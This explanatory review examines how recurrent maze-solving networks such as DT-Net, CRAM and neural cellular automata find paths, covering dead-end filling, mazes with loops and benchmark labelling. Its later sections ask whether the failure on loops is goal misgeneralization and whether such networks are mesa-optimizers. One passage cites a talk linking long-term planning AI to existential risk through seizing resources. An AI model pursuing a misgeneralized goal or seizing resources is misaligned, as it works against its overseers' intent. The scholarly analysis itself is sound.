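Other energy functions of this kind have the same problem. Suppose each cell adds $a$ to the energy and each pair subtracts $b$. Dead ends switch off only if $a$ is greater than $b$. The path's energy, $(a-b)L - b$, then rises with $L$, so the empty board has lower energy once the path is long enough.

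Hoover and colleagues found that in the trained model, too, the empty board had lower energy than the solution in every maze they used for development. Exact solvers such as toulbar2, which look for the lowest possible energy, therefore can't find the path when given CRAM's costs. The path is a local minimum, meaning that no change to a single cell lowers the energy, and CRAM reaches it because it starts from the full board.

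If the illustrative search started from the empty board, it would make no moves in a maze with a long path, since no cell would have two neighbours on. Even a small gap in a solved path usually makes the search fail. If one cell in the middle of the path is off, the search can either switch it back on or switch off one of its two neighbours, which now look like dead ends. It picks among these three moves at random, so it repairs the path one time in three. Otherwise the gap widens to two cells, neither of which has two neighbours on, and the search erases the rest of the path.

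The weights contain only part of the algorithm. Training produced the local test for a dead end, but the researchers chose the starting board and the rule for making moves. In DT-Net, a learned opening layer computes the first state from the maze image, so an explanation of that network would also have to include its starting state.

### How much CRAM says about DT-Net

Hoover's group also designed CRAM's maze model to assume that only nearby cells matter and that the same costs apply everywhere. This makes the comparison with DT-Net fairer, because convolutions build in the same assumptions.

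A more important difference is memory. CRAM's search stores one bit per cell, which is enough for dead-end filling but not for the distance marks of breadth-first search, so it had little else to learn that would solve perfect mazes. CRAM solves none of the test mazes in Maze-Hard, a benchmark whose mazes contain loops. DT-Net has 128 numbers per pixel and could in principle have learned a flood, so CRAM's result is weak evidence about which method the larger network would learn.

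Networks of DT-Net's design can also recover from the finished state of a different maze, but the illustrated version of CRAM cannot. A search that repairs a single missing cell only a third of the time would almost never do so. DT-Net is therefore unlikely to be a larger copy of CRAM, even if both usually remove the same cells.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) partly reverse-engineered a larger network, a recurrent convolutional one that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. Garriga-Alonso co-wrote the paper, which grew out of the earlier maze experiment. The team found channels of the network's state that store planned moves. High activity at a position in one of these channels means that a box there will be pushed in that channel's assigned direction. They also found that the convolution weights between these channels encode how a move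 changes position.

The same approach to DT-Net would start by looking for channels that record which cells are still open, then check whether the weights between them count each cell's open side neighbours and keep the cell open only if there are at least two. If DT-Net uses directional bits instead, it should have separate channels for the different directions, with weights that pass information along corridors. Changing those channels during a run would test whether the network depends on them.

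## What do networks learn when training mazes contain loops?

Networks trained on mazes with loops solve many mazes that dead-end filling cannot, but they become worse at large mazes. Knutson and colleagues found this by retraining DT-Net and two other designs. No one has identified the method the retrained networks use. To choose between the two sides of a loop, a network has to compare their lengths, which a record of open cells cannot store. CRAM, the small model whose weights encode dead-end filling, solves none of the mazes in a benchmark of mazes with loops. After its designers added a layer that stores distance from the goal, it solved 999 of 1,000.

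### Retraining on 9×9 mazes

For retraining, the researchers used only 9×9 mazes and varied the percolation $p$ of the training set. Because PI-Net's published code was hard to adapt for training, they built IT-Net to replace it. IT-Net is an implicit version of DT-Net with 1.37 million weights, and it repeats its block until its state nearly stops changing, up to a maximum of 100 iterations. The third design, FF-Net, is a 30-layer feed-forward baseline with 8.89 million weights.

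The researchers trained each network for 100 passes through 90,000 mazes, then tested it on 1,000 mazes for every combination of size and percolation. Raising the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 sharply increased the average accuracy over all test mazes, especially for DT-Net. Knutson's thesis describes this change as adding loops to "relatively few mazes". At $p = 0.01$, about 15% of 9×9 mazes have a loop, and more than nine in ten of those have only one. That is about 13,400 of the training mazes, so even this tiny change in $p$ gave the networks plenty of examples to learn from.

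Overall accuracy rose with training percolation, but accuracy on larger mazes fell. DT-Net trained without loops solved all the larger perfect mazes, while the versions trained with loops extrapolated less well.

An invented example shows how both trends can hold at once. Suppose the test covers five sizes and five percolation values, and that almost every maze has a loop except at $p = 0$. Dead-end filling solves the five combinations at $p = 0$ and almost nothing else, so it averages about 20%. A network that solves 90% of mazes at the two smallest sizes and 40% at the other three, at every percolation value, averages 60%. Its average is about three times as high, although its accuracy on large perfect mazes has dropped from 100% to 40%.

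Knutson takes the jump at $p = 0.01$ to indicate that the network has switched to emulating a different algorithm. The joint paper calls the jump only "a possible indication" of this, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Any method that handles some loops would produce a jump, and the new method could be an extension of the old one in which the network still fills dead ends and then removes the longer side of each loop. Plotting the retrained network's output after every iteration would show whether dead ends still disappear from their tips inward.

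Knutson and colleagues looked for a pattern in the maze sizes and percolation values that each network could handle. They found only that accuracy falls as the test mazes become less like the training mazes. A network running one general procedure should not behave like that. The outputs also looked less consistent than those of the original DT-Net, which made them hard to match to any algorithm.

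The comparison also seems to rely on only one network for each design and training percolation. Training took about 180 GPU hours at roughly 10 hours per network, which implies about 18 networks across the three designs. Networks of DT-Net's design vary a lot between training runs, so any single result could be due to luck. The overall trend is more reliable, since DT-Net and IT-Net both show it despite their different architectures and training methods.

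IT-Net also gave an unexpected result. When trained without loops, it solved mazes with loops better than the other two designs trained the same way. A network that followed dead-end filling exactly would solve none of them, so IT-Net must have learned something else from the same kind of mazes. In one example with loops, it drew a shortest path of length 9 that differed from the labelled one. In another, it drew a valid path of length 11 where the paper gives the shortest as 8. (One of those two numbers must be wrong, because any two routes between the same cells of a square grid differ by an even number of steps.)

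### Why loops require a comparison of lengths

Dead-end filling needs one bit per cell, however large the maze is. Comparing the two sides of a loop usually requires counting steps, and the counts grow with the maze. Paths are at most 48 steps long in a 9×9 perfect maze but can be thousands of steps long in a 99×99 maze.

This may be why training with loops hurts extrapolation. For example, a network could compare short lengths by how much a signal has faded along each side of a loop. That would work on 9×9 mazes even if it were inaccurate over hundreds of steps. Breadth-first search can avoid large counts by storing only their remainders, but training on small mazes does little to favor that solution. The retraining experiments did not test this explanation.

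### A distance layer for CRAM

Maze-Hard, a benchmark released with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells. Their solutions are at least 110 steps long, and CRAM's original energy fails on them because they contain loops.

Hoover and colleagues therefore gave every open cell $i$ a hidden number $z_i$. Before the search for the path begins, all the hidden numbers update together until they settle:

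$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{m}\Big(g_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} z_j\Big)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of open side neighbours of $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Training sets $m$, which must be greater than 4. A cell has at most four neighbours, so each update shrinks the largest error to at most $4/m$ of its previous size. The numbers therefore converge to the same values from any starting values.

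If they start at zero, the signal from the goal advances one cell per update. Repeating the update gives the final values as a sum over walks from the goal:

$$z_i = \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{w_k(i)}{m^{k+1}}$$

where $w_k(i)$ is the number of walks of $k$ steps from the goal to $i$, including those that double back. Each extra step divides a walk's contribution by $m$, so the values fall with distance from the goal. They are not exact distances. If $m$ is close to 4, a longer route with many variants could outweigh a shorter one.

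The values also shrink by a factor of more than 3.7 at every step along a plain corridor. After 110 steps, they are below $10^{-62}$, too small for single precision, so a program would need double precision or logarithms.

Next, each cell divides a total weight of 1 among itself and its open neighbours. A neighbour's share is proportional to its hidden value times a learned preference for its direction. The largest share normally goes to a neighbour closer to the goal, so the cell in effect points to that neighbour. Together the pointers form a tree rooted at the goal. A tree has no loops, so dead-end filling works on it.

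The earlier ring of eight cells shows the effect. The start is next to corner P, and the goal G is next to corner Q. The short side has one cell, x, between the corners, and the long side has five, r1 to r5, with r1 next to Q and r5 next to P.

| Cell | Steps to G | Points to | Switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1 | G | never |
| x | 2 | Q | never |
| P | 3 | x | never |
| r1 | 2 | Q | fourth round |
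| r2 | 3 | r1 | third round |
| r3 | 4 | r2 | second round |
| r4 | 5 | r3 | first round |
| r5 | 4 | P | first round |

Cell r4 is equally far from the goal in both directions, and in this example it points to r3. Neither r4 nor r5 points to the other, so the ring is cut between them, leaving two dead branches. The collision solver in Pullen's catalogue cuts loops on the same principle.

CRAM's extended energy is lower when two neighbouring cells are both on and one points to the other. A cell in the middle of a branch has two such links, while a cell at the tip has one. The search again starts with every open cell on, and the tips switch off first. Unlike the original maze search, this one updates all cells at the same time and lets them take values between off and on.

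The extension adds 11 learned numbers to CRAM's 18. The new numbers are $m$, five direction preferences and five link strengths, with the cell itself counting as a fifth direction. Training takes about half a minute on one graphics processor. The models from three training runs each solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes.

All three runs failed on the same maze, where a six-cell dead end along the border, next to the path, stays on when it should switch off. CRAM's original costs cover the whole 3×3 window around a cell, so cells in the dead end can support one another even though the pointers don't require them. No cell switches off first, so the pruning never starts. A ring survives ordinary dead-end filling for a similar reason.

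This model shows that a distance field and dead-end filling are enough to solve Maze-Hard, but it doesn't show that a network would learn the combination from training. Hoover and colleagues knew that the task required distances and designed the layer to provide them. When they removed the fixed signal at the goal and let the model learn an input for each type of cell, it solved none of 300 development mazes over three runs. When they replaced the shares with a separate gate for each pair of cells, it solved none of 100. They say that learning such hidden quantities without knowing the task in advance is an open problem.

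### How the path forms in neural cellular automata

A neural cellular automaton is a cellular automaton whose update rule is a small trained network. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) uses cells that each see a 3×3 window, and a random 80% of them update at each step. These networks have no hand-designed distance layer, so whatever they use to choose between routes comes from training.

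The researchers first trained an automaton with about 10,000 weights on the same kind of 9×9 perfect mazes as DT-Net. It reached 100% accuracy on 201×201 mazes when run for 13,000 steps, compared with DT-Net's 74%. Pictures of its states show activity spreading through the corridors in parallel, then waves running back and erasing the dead ends. The erasing phase looks like dead-end filling. The spreading phase may be necessary because the automaton starts from random noise, whereas dead-end filling starts with every corridor open. Etcheverry and colleagues call the method "seemingly exact", but they based this on pictures and did not compare the method with a dead-end-filling program.

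This automaton also repaired its path and went on to solve the maze when the researchers set round patches of its cells to zero after 6,000 steps. Strict dead-end filling could not make such a repair. The automaton's training had included random damage and sudden changes of maze.

The automaton trained on Maze-Hard is larger, with 41,000 weights. In the example shown, it settles the unambiguous parts of the path within 15 steps. It then completes a valid route that is too long, replaces part of it with a shorter alternative, and settles on a shortest path. Unlike dead-end filling, this network picks one side of a loop and can later change to the other.

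The network's speed also suggests that it does not flood the maze from one end. On 679 mazes that both it and the Tiny Recursive Model solved, its output became correct and stayed correct after 42 updates on average. Its signals move one cell per update and cannot pass through walls, but they can cut corners diagonally, covering two steps of the path at once. A flood from one end of a 110-step path would therefore need at least 55 updates, even if the path turned at every step.

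The automaton usually finishes before a signal from the goal could travel all the way to the start, so it can't depend on such a signal. Floods from both ends could meet in time on a winding path, but they would leave few steps for tracing the path back. More likely, the network determines much of the path locally. If a loop touches the rest of the maze at only two points, comparing its sides is enough to choose between them without computing the distance to the goal.

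The Tiny Recursive Model, in which every cell can read every other cell directly, needed only about three predictions on the same mazes. Its intermediate outputs jump to the solution without an advancing front, so the visible spread of a path comes partly from restricting each cell to its neighbours.

### Many shortest paths, one label

Maze-Hard scores usually count an output as correct only if it matches the labelled path exactly. This is misleading because the mazes have many shortest paths. Hoover and colleagues found at least 512 in every training maze they used for development. Nine separate loops, each with two equally short sides, would produce that number, since $2^9 = 512$. A perfect solver that picked among 512 shortest paths at random would match the label 0.2% of the time.

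A network that scores 90% has therefore learned how the labelling program breaks ties as well as how to find short routes. Some tie-breaking rules are easy to imitate. Hoover and colleagues describe the labels as the paths that breadth-first search finds when it checks neighbours in the order down, left, right, up. If that search runs from the start, at each step its path takes the first of those directions that leads closer to the goal. A network can reproduce this with a distance field and a preference for each direction, and CRAM's extension has both.

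Etcheverry and colleagues say instead that the official labels come from A*, a search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which cells to explore first. They trained and scored their automaton on these labels, then again on labels from breadth-first search. A single run matched 86.6% of the A* labels and 94.7% of the breadth-first labels. Part of the gain may come from extra training data, because they added rotated and reflected mazes only when training on the breadth-first labels.

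They distinguish three standards. A valid output is one unbranched path from start to goal, an optimal output is also as short as possible, and an exact output matches the label. When they ran the automaton 128 times per maze and kept the most confident answer, over 98% of outputs were valid with either set of labels, but only 89.2% matched the A* labels. Nearly a tenth of the outputs were therefore valid but not exact. Some of these were longer than necessary, and others may have been optimal.

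The disagreement about labels also affects the comparison with CRAM. Hoover and colleagues compare CRAM's 99.9% with the automaton's 89.2% and note that the automaton's figure used "the official A* targets". If CRAM's labels came from breadth-first search, the fairer comparison is with the automaton's 96.2% on breadth-first labels, again with 128 runs.

Ambiguous labels can also make training harder. If two sides of a loop are equally short and the label could mark either, the best prediction under a per-pixel loss is 50% for each cell on those sides. Rounding those predictions to black or white can leave both sides in the answer or neither. A network can avoid this only if it can learn the tie-breaking rule. Some of the mazes with loops in the retraining experiments would have had such ties.

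### What the other maze scores measure

Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, count any shortest path on Maze-Hard as correct. Each cell in their adaptive automaton learns where to read from, so it can read beyond its immediate neighbours. The table compares their results with the others. A dash means the paper gives no figure. The scores listed for the automata of Etcheverry and colleagues are from single runs.

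| Network | Connects start and goal | Shortest path | Exact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAM without the distance layer | – | – | 0% |
| CRAM with the distance layer | – | – | 99.9% |
| 3×3 automaton, A* labels | – | – | 86.6% |
| 3×3 automaton, breadth-first labels | – | – | 94.7% |
| Adaptive automaton | 98.6% | 94.2% | – |
| 3×3 automaton trained on short runs | 2.5% | 0.1% | – |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | – | – | 74.5% |
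| Tiny Recursive Model | – | – | 85.3% |

Spitznagel and Keuper conclude that their adaptive automaton beats the last two models, but they compare its shortest-path score with the others' exact-match scores. Those models may have drawn other shortest paths that counted as failures. The first column is an even weaker test because it requires only that the output connects the start and the goal without crossing walls, so dead-end filling would score 100% with every loop still in its answer.

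Spitznagel and Keuper also conclude from the 0.1% that purely local vision is not enough for these mazes. The automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues contradicts this, since it succeeds with cells that see the same 3×3 window. Short training runs are a more likely cause of the failure. Spitznagel and Keuper trained on runs of 18 to 24 steps, during which a signal can cross at most 24 cells, while the successful automaton trained on runs of 256 steps. They continued half of each batch from stored states, but each weight update still covered only one short run.

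To test whether the adaptive automaton had learned a general procedure, Spitznagel and Keuper ran it on 1,000 new 30×30 mazes generated with a randomized version of Prim's algorithm. The automaton connected the start and the goal in all of them and found a shortest path in 99.4%. They don't say whether these mazes contain loops, but the mazes probably don't, because Prim's algorithm builds spanning trees, which have no loops.

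The score doesn't show whether the test mazes contain loops. In the six mazes where the output was connected but not shortest, the network may have taken the longer side of a loop, or it may have drawn the only path with a few stray cells attached. If the mazes are perfect (loop-free), dead-end filling would solve all of them, and the test provides little evidence about how the network handles loops. Perfect test mazes would also explain why the network did better on unfamiliar mazes than on the kind it had trained on.

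The retrained DT-Net and IT-Net provide the main evidence on mazes that have loops and are larger than those in training. Etcheverry and colleagues tested larger sizes only on perfect mazes, and Hoover and colleagues ran the distance layer only on 30×30 mazes. The distance layer's update rule is the same at any size, so the layer could work on larger mazes as long as numerical precision is high enough to distinguish the tiny values far from the goal.

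## Why does training favour dead-end filling, and is the failure on loops goal misgeneralization?

DT-Net's training labels can't explain why it fills dead ends, because every correct method gives the same answer on the perfect mazes used in training. The preference must come from the network's design, the training procedure or the random starting weights. The evidence favours the design, since networks trained very differently also seem to prune dead ends, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failure on loops is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The evidence better fits a simpler description, in which DT-Net runs a sound algorithm on mazes outside that algorithm's range.

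### What the labels leave open

Many rules give the same solution on every perfect maze and differ only on mazes with loops. Here are five of them, applied to a maze with a ring hanging off the path and to a maze where two routes of different lengths lead to the goal.

| Rule | Hanging ring | Two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the shortest route | Erases the ring | Keeps the short route |
| Keep the longest route that repeats no cell | Erases the ring | Keeps the long route |
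| Keep every route that repeats no cell | Erases the ring | Keeps both |
| Keep only the cells that all routes share | Erases the ring | Leaves a gap |
| Fill dead ends | Keeps the ring | Keeps both |

Training on more mazes of the same kind would not help. A lattice of 5×5 nodes has 557,568,000 perfect mazes, and DT-Net trained on 50,000. Even if it trained on all of them, the five rules would still score the same, because none of those mazes has a loop.

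Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a neural network's weights can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends on random effects, such as the initial weights, and on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network design and training method to favour some functions over others.

Training may not regularly favour dead-end filling. The close match comes from one released network. Knutson and colleagues trained many other models and found no clear-cut evidence that any of them had learned an algorithm. IT-Net, which was also trained on perfect mazes, even solved some mazes with loops. The match in DT-Net may therefore be partly due to luck.

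### A local rule with little to store

Dead-end filling needs one bit per cell and updates each cell using only its neighbours, so a convolutional network may learn it more easily than a search that has to store distances.

The rule is easy to learn. Ten solved mazes were enough to train CRAM, the model with 18 learned numbers. Hoover and colleagues tuned its training on sets of 10 to 900 mazes and chose settings at which every run solved at least 99 of 100 held-out mazes. The training method also made little difference on mazes, although three of the twelve methods they tried solved only 49%, 16% and under 1% of Sudoku puzzles.

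CRAM had little else to learn, though, so its success doesn't show that a network with room for distances would prefer dead-end filling.

DT-Net had plenty of memory. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse in Looped Transformers* ran a test that froze each pixel's state, and the result suggests that DT-Net may store more than one bit per cell. If so, a shortage of memory can't explain why it learned dead-end filling.

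A network may be limited more by learning what to store than by how much it can store. The extended CRAM failed to learn its own input to the distance layer even from mazes with loops, where the labels required a choice between routes. Perfect mazes offer no such choice, so training on them favours learning distances even less.

An experiment could test this by giving DT-Net each cell's distance from the goal as an extra input channel while still training it only on perfect mazes. If the difficulty of computing distances rules out a search, some networks trained this way should choose the shorter side of a loop. If they all still keep both sides, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

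### A loss that rewards early answers

Garriga-Alonso's explanation is that progressive loss favours whichever algorithm needs the fewest iterations, because it scores the network after a random number of them. But the random numbers are less favourable to early answers than this suggests. The procedure runs $n$ iterations, then $k$ more, and scores the output after $n + k$. With the maximum set at 30, the chance that it scores an output after $t$ iterations or fewer is

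$$\Pr(n+k \le t) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=0}^{t-1}\frac{t-n}{30-n}.$$

For $t = 10$ this is 7%, and on average the scored output comes after about 23 iterations. Progressive loss therefore rewards early answers only occasionally, and its weight for mazes is 0.01.

The progressive term may matter more late in training, despite its small weight. Once the ordinary loss has fallen to 0.001, a progressive loss of 0.1 contributes about as much to the total after weighting, so it could still shape a network that already solves its training mazes.

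Bansal and colleagues gave the progressive term full weight for their odd-or-even task on strings of bits, and networks with recall then needed about half as many iterations as networks trained without the term. For mazes they used a weight of 0.01, and the benefit they emphasise is higher accuracy on large mazes.

The obvious ablation is to train several networks at each of three weights, 0, 0.01 and 1, and compare their outputs on mazes with loops to those of dead-end filling. If early answers matter, agreement should rise with the weight. The networks that Bansal and colleagues trained with recall alone would serve as the weight-0 group.

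### The simplest algorithm that fits

Knutson and colleagues ask whether these networks are "learning the simplest algorithm which fits the training data", but they don't define "simplest".

Parameter counts give only weak support to the idea that training favours dead-end filling because it is simpler. CRAM needs 18 learned parameters to fill dead ends and 29 to solve mazes with loops, but a difference of 11 is tiny compared with DT-Net's 0.78 million. The number of parameters a rule needs is also a poor guide to how easily training will find it.

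DT-Net's errors on unrestricted starts are a problem for this explanation, because the simplest rule as a programmer would write it would have solved those mazes too. A rule tied to three walls may be simpler for the network, since every start in its training mazes had three walls. But judging simplicity that way makes "simplest" mean little more than "whatever the network learned".

Testing whether training favours dead-end filling because it is simpler requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on which algorithm the network learned. Researchers could train fresh copies of DT-Net on mazes with loops, using the output of dead-end filling as the label for some copies and the shortest path for others. If dead-end filling is simpler for this design, the first group should learn faster and with fewer examples. For a fair comparison, the shortest-path labels would need a consistent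 rule for choosing between equally short paths.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a substitute for the intended goal can be easier to learn if it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In a solved perfect maze, every open cell away from the endpoints is an example of the dead-end test, but no cell is an example of choosing the shorter of two routes. This explains why a network might learn the dead-end test first, even if training does not generally favour simple algorithms.

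### What similar networks have in common

Several networks trained in other ways also appear to prune dead ends. The first recurrent maze solvers were scored only on their last output, and PI-Net was trained without progressive loss. Esteves and colleagues scored their network on the next move and still saw the dead ends settle first. CRAM was trained on finished solutions without running any iterations.

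Progressive loss therefore can't be necessary for pruning in general. These systems share a design in which the same rule updates every cell from nearby cells, so that design is the best candidate for the common cause.

This is weak evidence about the exact algorithm, since researchers judged most of these resemblances by eye. A better comparison would be to train a model that isn't limited to local updates, such as the Tiny Recursive Model, on perfect mazes and then test it on mazes with loops. If it also kept whole loops, local updates could not be the main reason networks keep them.

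### What goal misgeneralization means

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, to train a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse could still find its way through a maze, but it went to the corner instead of the cheese.

Their formal test compares two explanations of the mouse's behaviour. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. One explanation is that something trying to maximise a reward $R$ produced it, and the other is that a fixed policy $d$ did, with no reward in view:

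$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or policy is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck from a different start.

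Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any learning system. They look for bad behaviour in the new setting, abilities that visibly survive there, and a non-trivial task that the system performs nearly as well as possible. The system does not need to represent a goal internally. They even count an image classifier that was meant to tell wolves from huskies but detected snow.

They also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could learn to do the task well with little further training compared with learning it from scratch. Otherwise, they call it a capability failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same distinction between acting incompetently and competently advancing the wrong goal.

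### The case for applying it to DT-Net

DT-Net makes systematic errors on mazes with loops. It still erases the dead branches and keeps the route to the goal, and its output almost always equals that of dead-end filling. It therefore scores very well on the task "keep everything that isn't a dead end", which also fitted the training mazes perfectly. This behaviour meets Shah and colleagues' three main requirements for goal misgeneralization.

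Shah and colleagues don't require an internal goal, so the term can apply to DT-Net even though it may not have one. The lack of training examples with two routes doesn't rule out the term either. The mouse never saw cheese outside the corner in training, and Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization arises because the feedback leaves several goals possible. The intended answer is also clear when a maze has a hanging ring.

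More varied training also seems to have a similar effect in both cases. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to run right, and it often skipped the coin when they moved it. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the system skipped it much less often. Likewise, networks trained on a set of mazes in which about 15% have a loop solve many more mazes with loops, although they get worse at large mazes. But adding the missing cases would help under almost any explanation, so this parallel is little evidence about whether the failure on loops is goal misgeneralization.

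### The case against

The mouse took a good route to the wrong place. DT-Net's output on a maze with a loop connects the right endpoints, so the network has not swapped one destination for another. But the output often isn't a route, because the way the network selects cells leaves in a whole ring.

One can change the mouse's destination without changing its skill at navigating. It is hard to identify the corresponding parts of DT-Net, because erasing dead ends would be both its skill and its supposed goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled answers, as DT-Net did.

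Their formal test probably also counts against calling the failure on loops goal misgeneralization. A short fixed rule reproduces nearly all of DT-Net's outputs, so an explanation in terms of reward adds little. But the result would depend on the weights $\eta$, and there is no agreed way to choose them for a maze solver.

The paper *CoinRun* (2023) sets a stricter standard for goal misgeneralization, requiring the system to act as a maximiser of the same unintended reward in both the training and test environments. If the reward is for matching dead-end filling, DT-Net could meet this standard on mazes with dead-end starts. It no longer does once the test includes unrestricted starts, because there it departs from dead-end filling too.

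Whether DT-Net is capable of the intended task in the sense of Shah and colleagues is still open. Knutson and colleagues retrained networks from random weights, which doesn't show how quickly the released network could adapt. A better test would continue training the released network on mazes with loops and compare it with a randomly initialised network of the same design. If both took equally long to learn to choose the shorter side, the failure on loops would be a failure of capability. If the released network learned much faster, that would favour calling the failure goal misgeneralization, though some of the advantage might come from already recognising walls and corridors.

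Knutson and colleagues write in their abstract that the results show such networks are "not immune" to goal misgeneralization, but in their discussion they write only that it "may be the cause". The evidence better supports the more cautious claim.

### Two simpler descriptions

One alternative explanation is that the training data were underspecified, meaning that several rules fit them. Another is that DT-Net runs dead-end filling on mazes where that algorithm doesn't work. Both could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

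| Description | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified data | Networks trained on the same mazes can differ on loops | DT-Net and PI-Net do differ |
| Algorithm outside its range | The exact wrong output; more iterations don't help | DT-Net matches both closely |
| Goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues define it | A little further training gives shortest paths | Not tested on the released network |

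Underspecification is also consistent with DT-Net's trouble with unrestricted starts, because the training mazes never showed such starts, but it doesn't predict which errors will occur. Dead-end filling predicts the errors on loops almost exactly. However, it handles unrestricted starts correctly, so it wrongly predicts that DT-Net will too. Goal misgeneralization doesn't explain the failures on unrestricted starts either, since those errors have no clear pattern that would point to another task.

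The description in terms of range also suggests a way to fix the failure without retraining. If a program first walled off the longer side of each loop, DT-Net would receive a perfect maze, which it should solve as long as the start is a dead end. The program would have to compare route lengths, the part of the task that DT-Net's training never required.

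## Does a network that fills dead ends search for a path?

Dead-end filling finds a path without searching for one, if searching means proposing routes and choosing the best. The rule never builds, scores or compares routes. It is harder to say whether DT-Net searches, because that depends on what happens inside the network, and nobody has decoded its weights.

Researchers asked whether the network searches for a path because they wanted a small example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself runs an optimization. Garriga-Alonso decided that the maze network was too limited for this and began studying the network that plays Sokoban instead.

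### Mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for network weights that lower the loss. If the resulting network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer.

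The network's objective may then differ from the one used in training. In one of their examples, a system earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to head for doors or for anything red, and its training results would be the same either way. Goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues broadly define it, doesn't require the system to have an internal objective, but a mesa-optimizer must have one.

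By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running a search, because its designer did the searching. By the same reasoning, DT-Net's success on perfect mazes doesn't make it an optimizer, and its agreement with dead-end filling doesn't show whether it is one.

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so they offered theoretical arguments instead of examples. Garriga-Alonso wanted to test the idea on real networks. In his 2023 talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, he said systems that plan for long-term goals are the most likely source of existential risk "without human intervention", because many goals are easier to reach after seizing resources. He added that very little empirical work had examined whether trained networks acquire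 such goals.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to explain why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. A program that lists every turn through a long maze is longer than one that uses a general method for finding paths. If training favours short programs, it might therefore produce a general solver even from a single maze. They assume that this solver would be an optimizer.

Dead-end filling is a problem for that last assumption. A hand-built network that fills dead ends solves every perfect maze with only 17 nonzero weights and biases, yet it evaluates no plans. A maze solver can therefore be short and general without meeting their definition.

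Their other hypotheses make conflicting predictions about DT-Net. They expect a penalty on computing time to discourage mesa-optimizers, because training would favour ready-made heuristics over a slow search. Progressive loss should have this effect if, as Garriga-Alonso thought, it rewards fast algorithms. But they also expect recurrent networks to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers, because they can store intermediate results and keep working on them.

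### Is dead-end filling an optimizer?

Garriga-Alonso inferred the procedure from the network's unrolled outputs and said it was technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two marked cells. But he thought this range of goals was too narrow to teach researchers much about more capable mesa-optimizers.

The first part of his claim has some merit. If the goal moves, the rule keeps a different set of cells without retraining. Its answer is also global, because whether a junction stays open can depend on a cell hundreds of steps away.

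One can even describe filling as eliminating candidate routes. In a perfect maze, exactly one route leads from the start to each other cell. The small maze with the path S–a–b–G and the side branch a–c–d therefore has five routes out of S. Filling d removes the route S–a–c–d, and filling c removes S–a–c, which leaves S–a, S–a–b and the full solution, S–a–b–G.

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power by how many times a process halves the set of possibilities. A 9×9 maze has 48 routes out of the start, so singling out one of them takes

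$$\log_2 48 \approx 5.6$$

halvings. But this measures only how far a process narrows the possibilities. A stored table of answers would narrow them just as far without any search.

The routes also appear only in the description. The rule only counts open neighbours and never checks whether a route reaches the goal. It would fill d in the same way even if a wall separated the goal from the start.

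Dead-end filling always outputs the largest set of open cells that contains the start and the goal and in which every other cell in the set has at least two neighbours in the set. Hubinger and colleagues would call maximizing the size of this set a behavioural objective, meaning one that an observer can infer from what a system does. Even a system as simple as a bottle cap has a behavioural objective. A mesa-objective is one that the system itself uses to choose between options. Dead-end filling never counts the cells in a set or compares two sets, so it has no mesa-objective of this kind.

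The answer can depend on how the rule is implemented. CRAM fills dead ends by lowering an explicit energy, which is closer to the definition. However, its designers supplied the search, and the path does not minimize the energy.

Other definitions of optimization are broader. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the concept "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned other attempts, including one by Alex Flint. Flint defines optimization by behaviour: a system optimizes if it tends to reach the same small set of end states from many starting points, even when disturbed along the way.

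By that standard, DT-Net has a better claim than dead-end filling, the algorithm it resembles. Networks of its design recovered even from another maze's finished state, which strict dead-end filling cannot do. Garriga-Alonso's "technically" is easier to defend under Flint's definition than Hubinger's, but the best evidence for it is this recovery, which his account of the procedure doesn't explain.

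### Search or heuristic?

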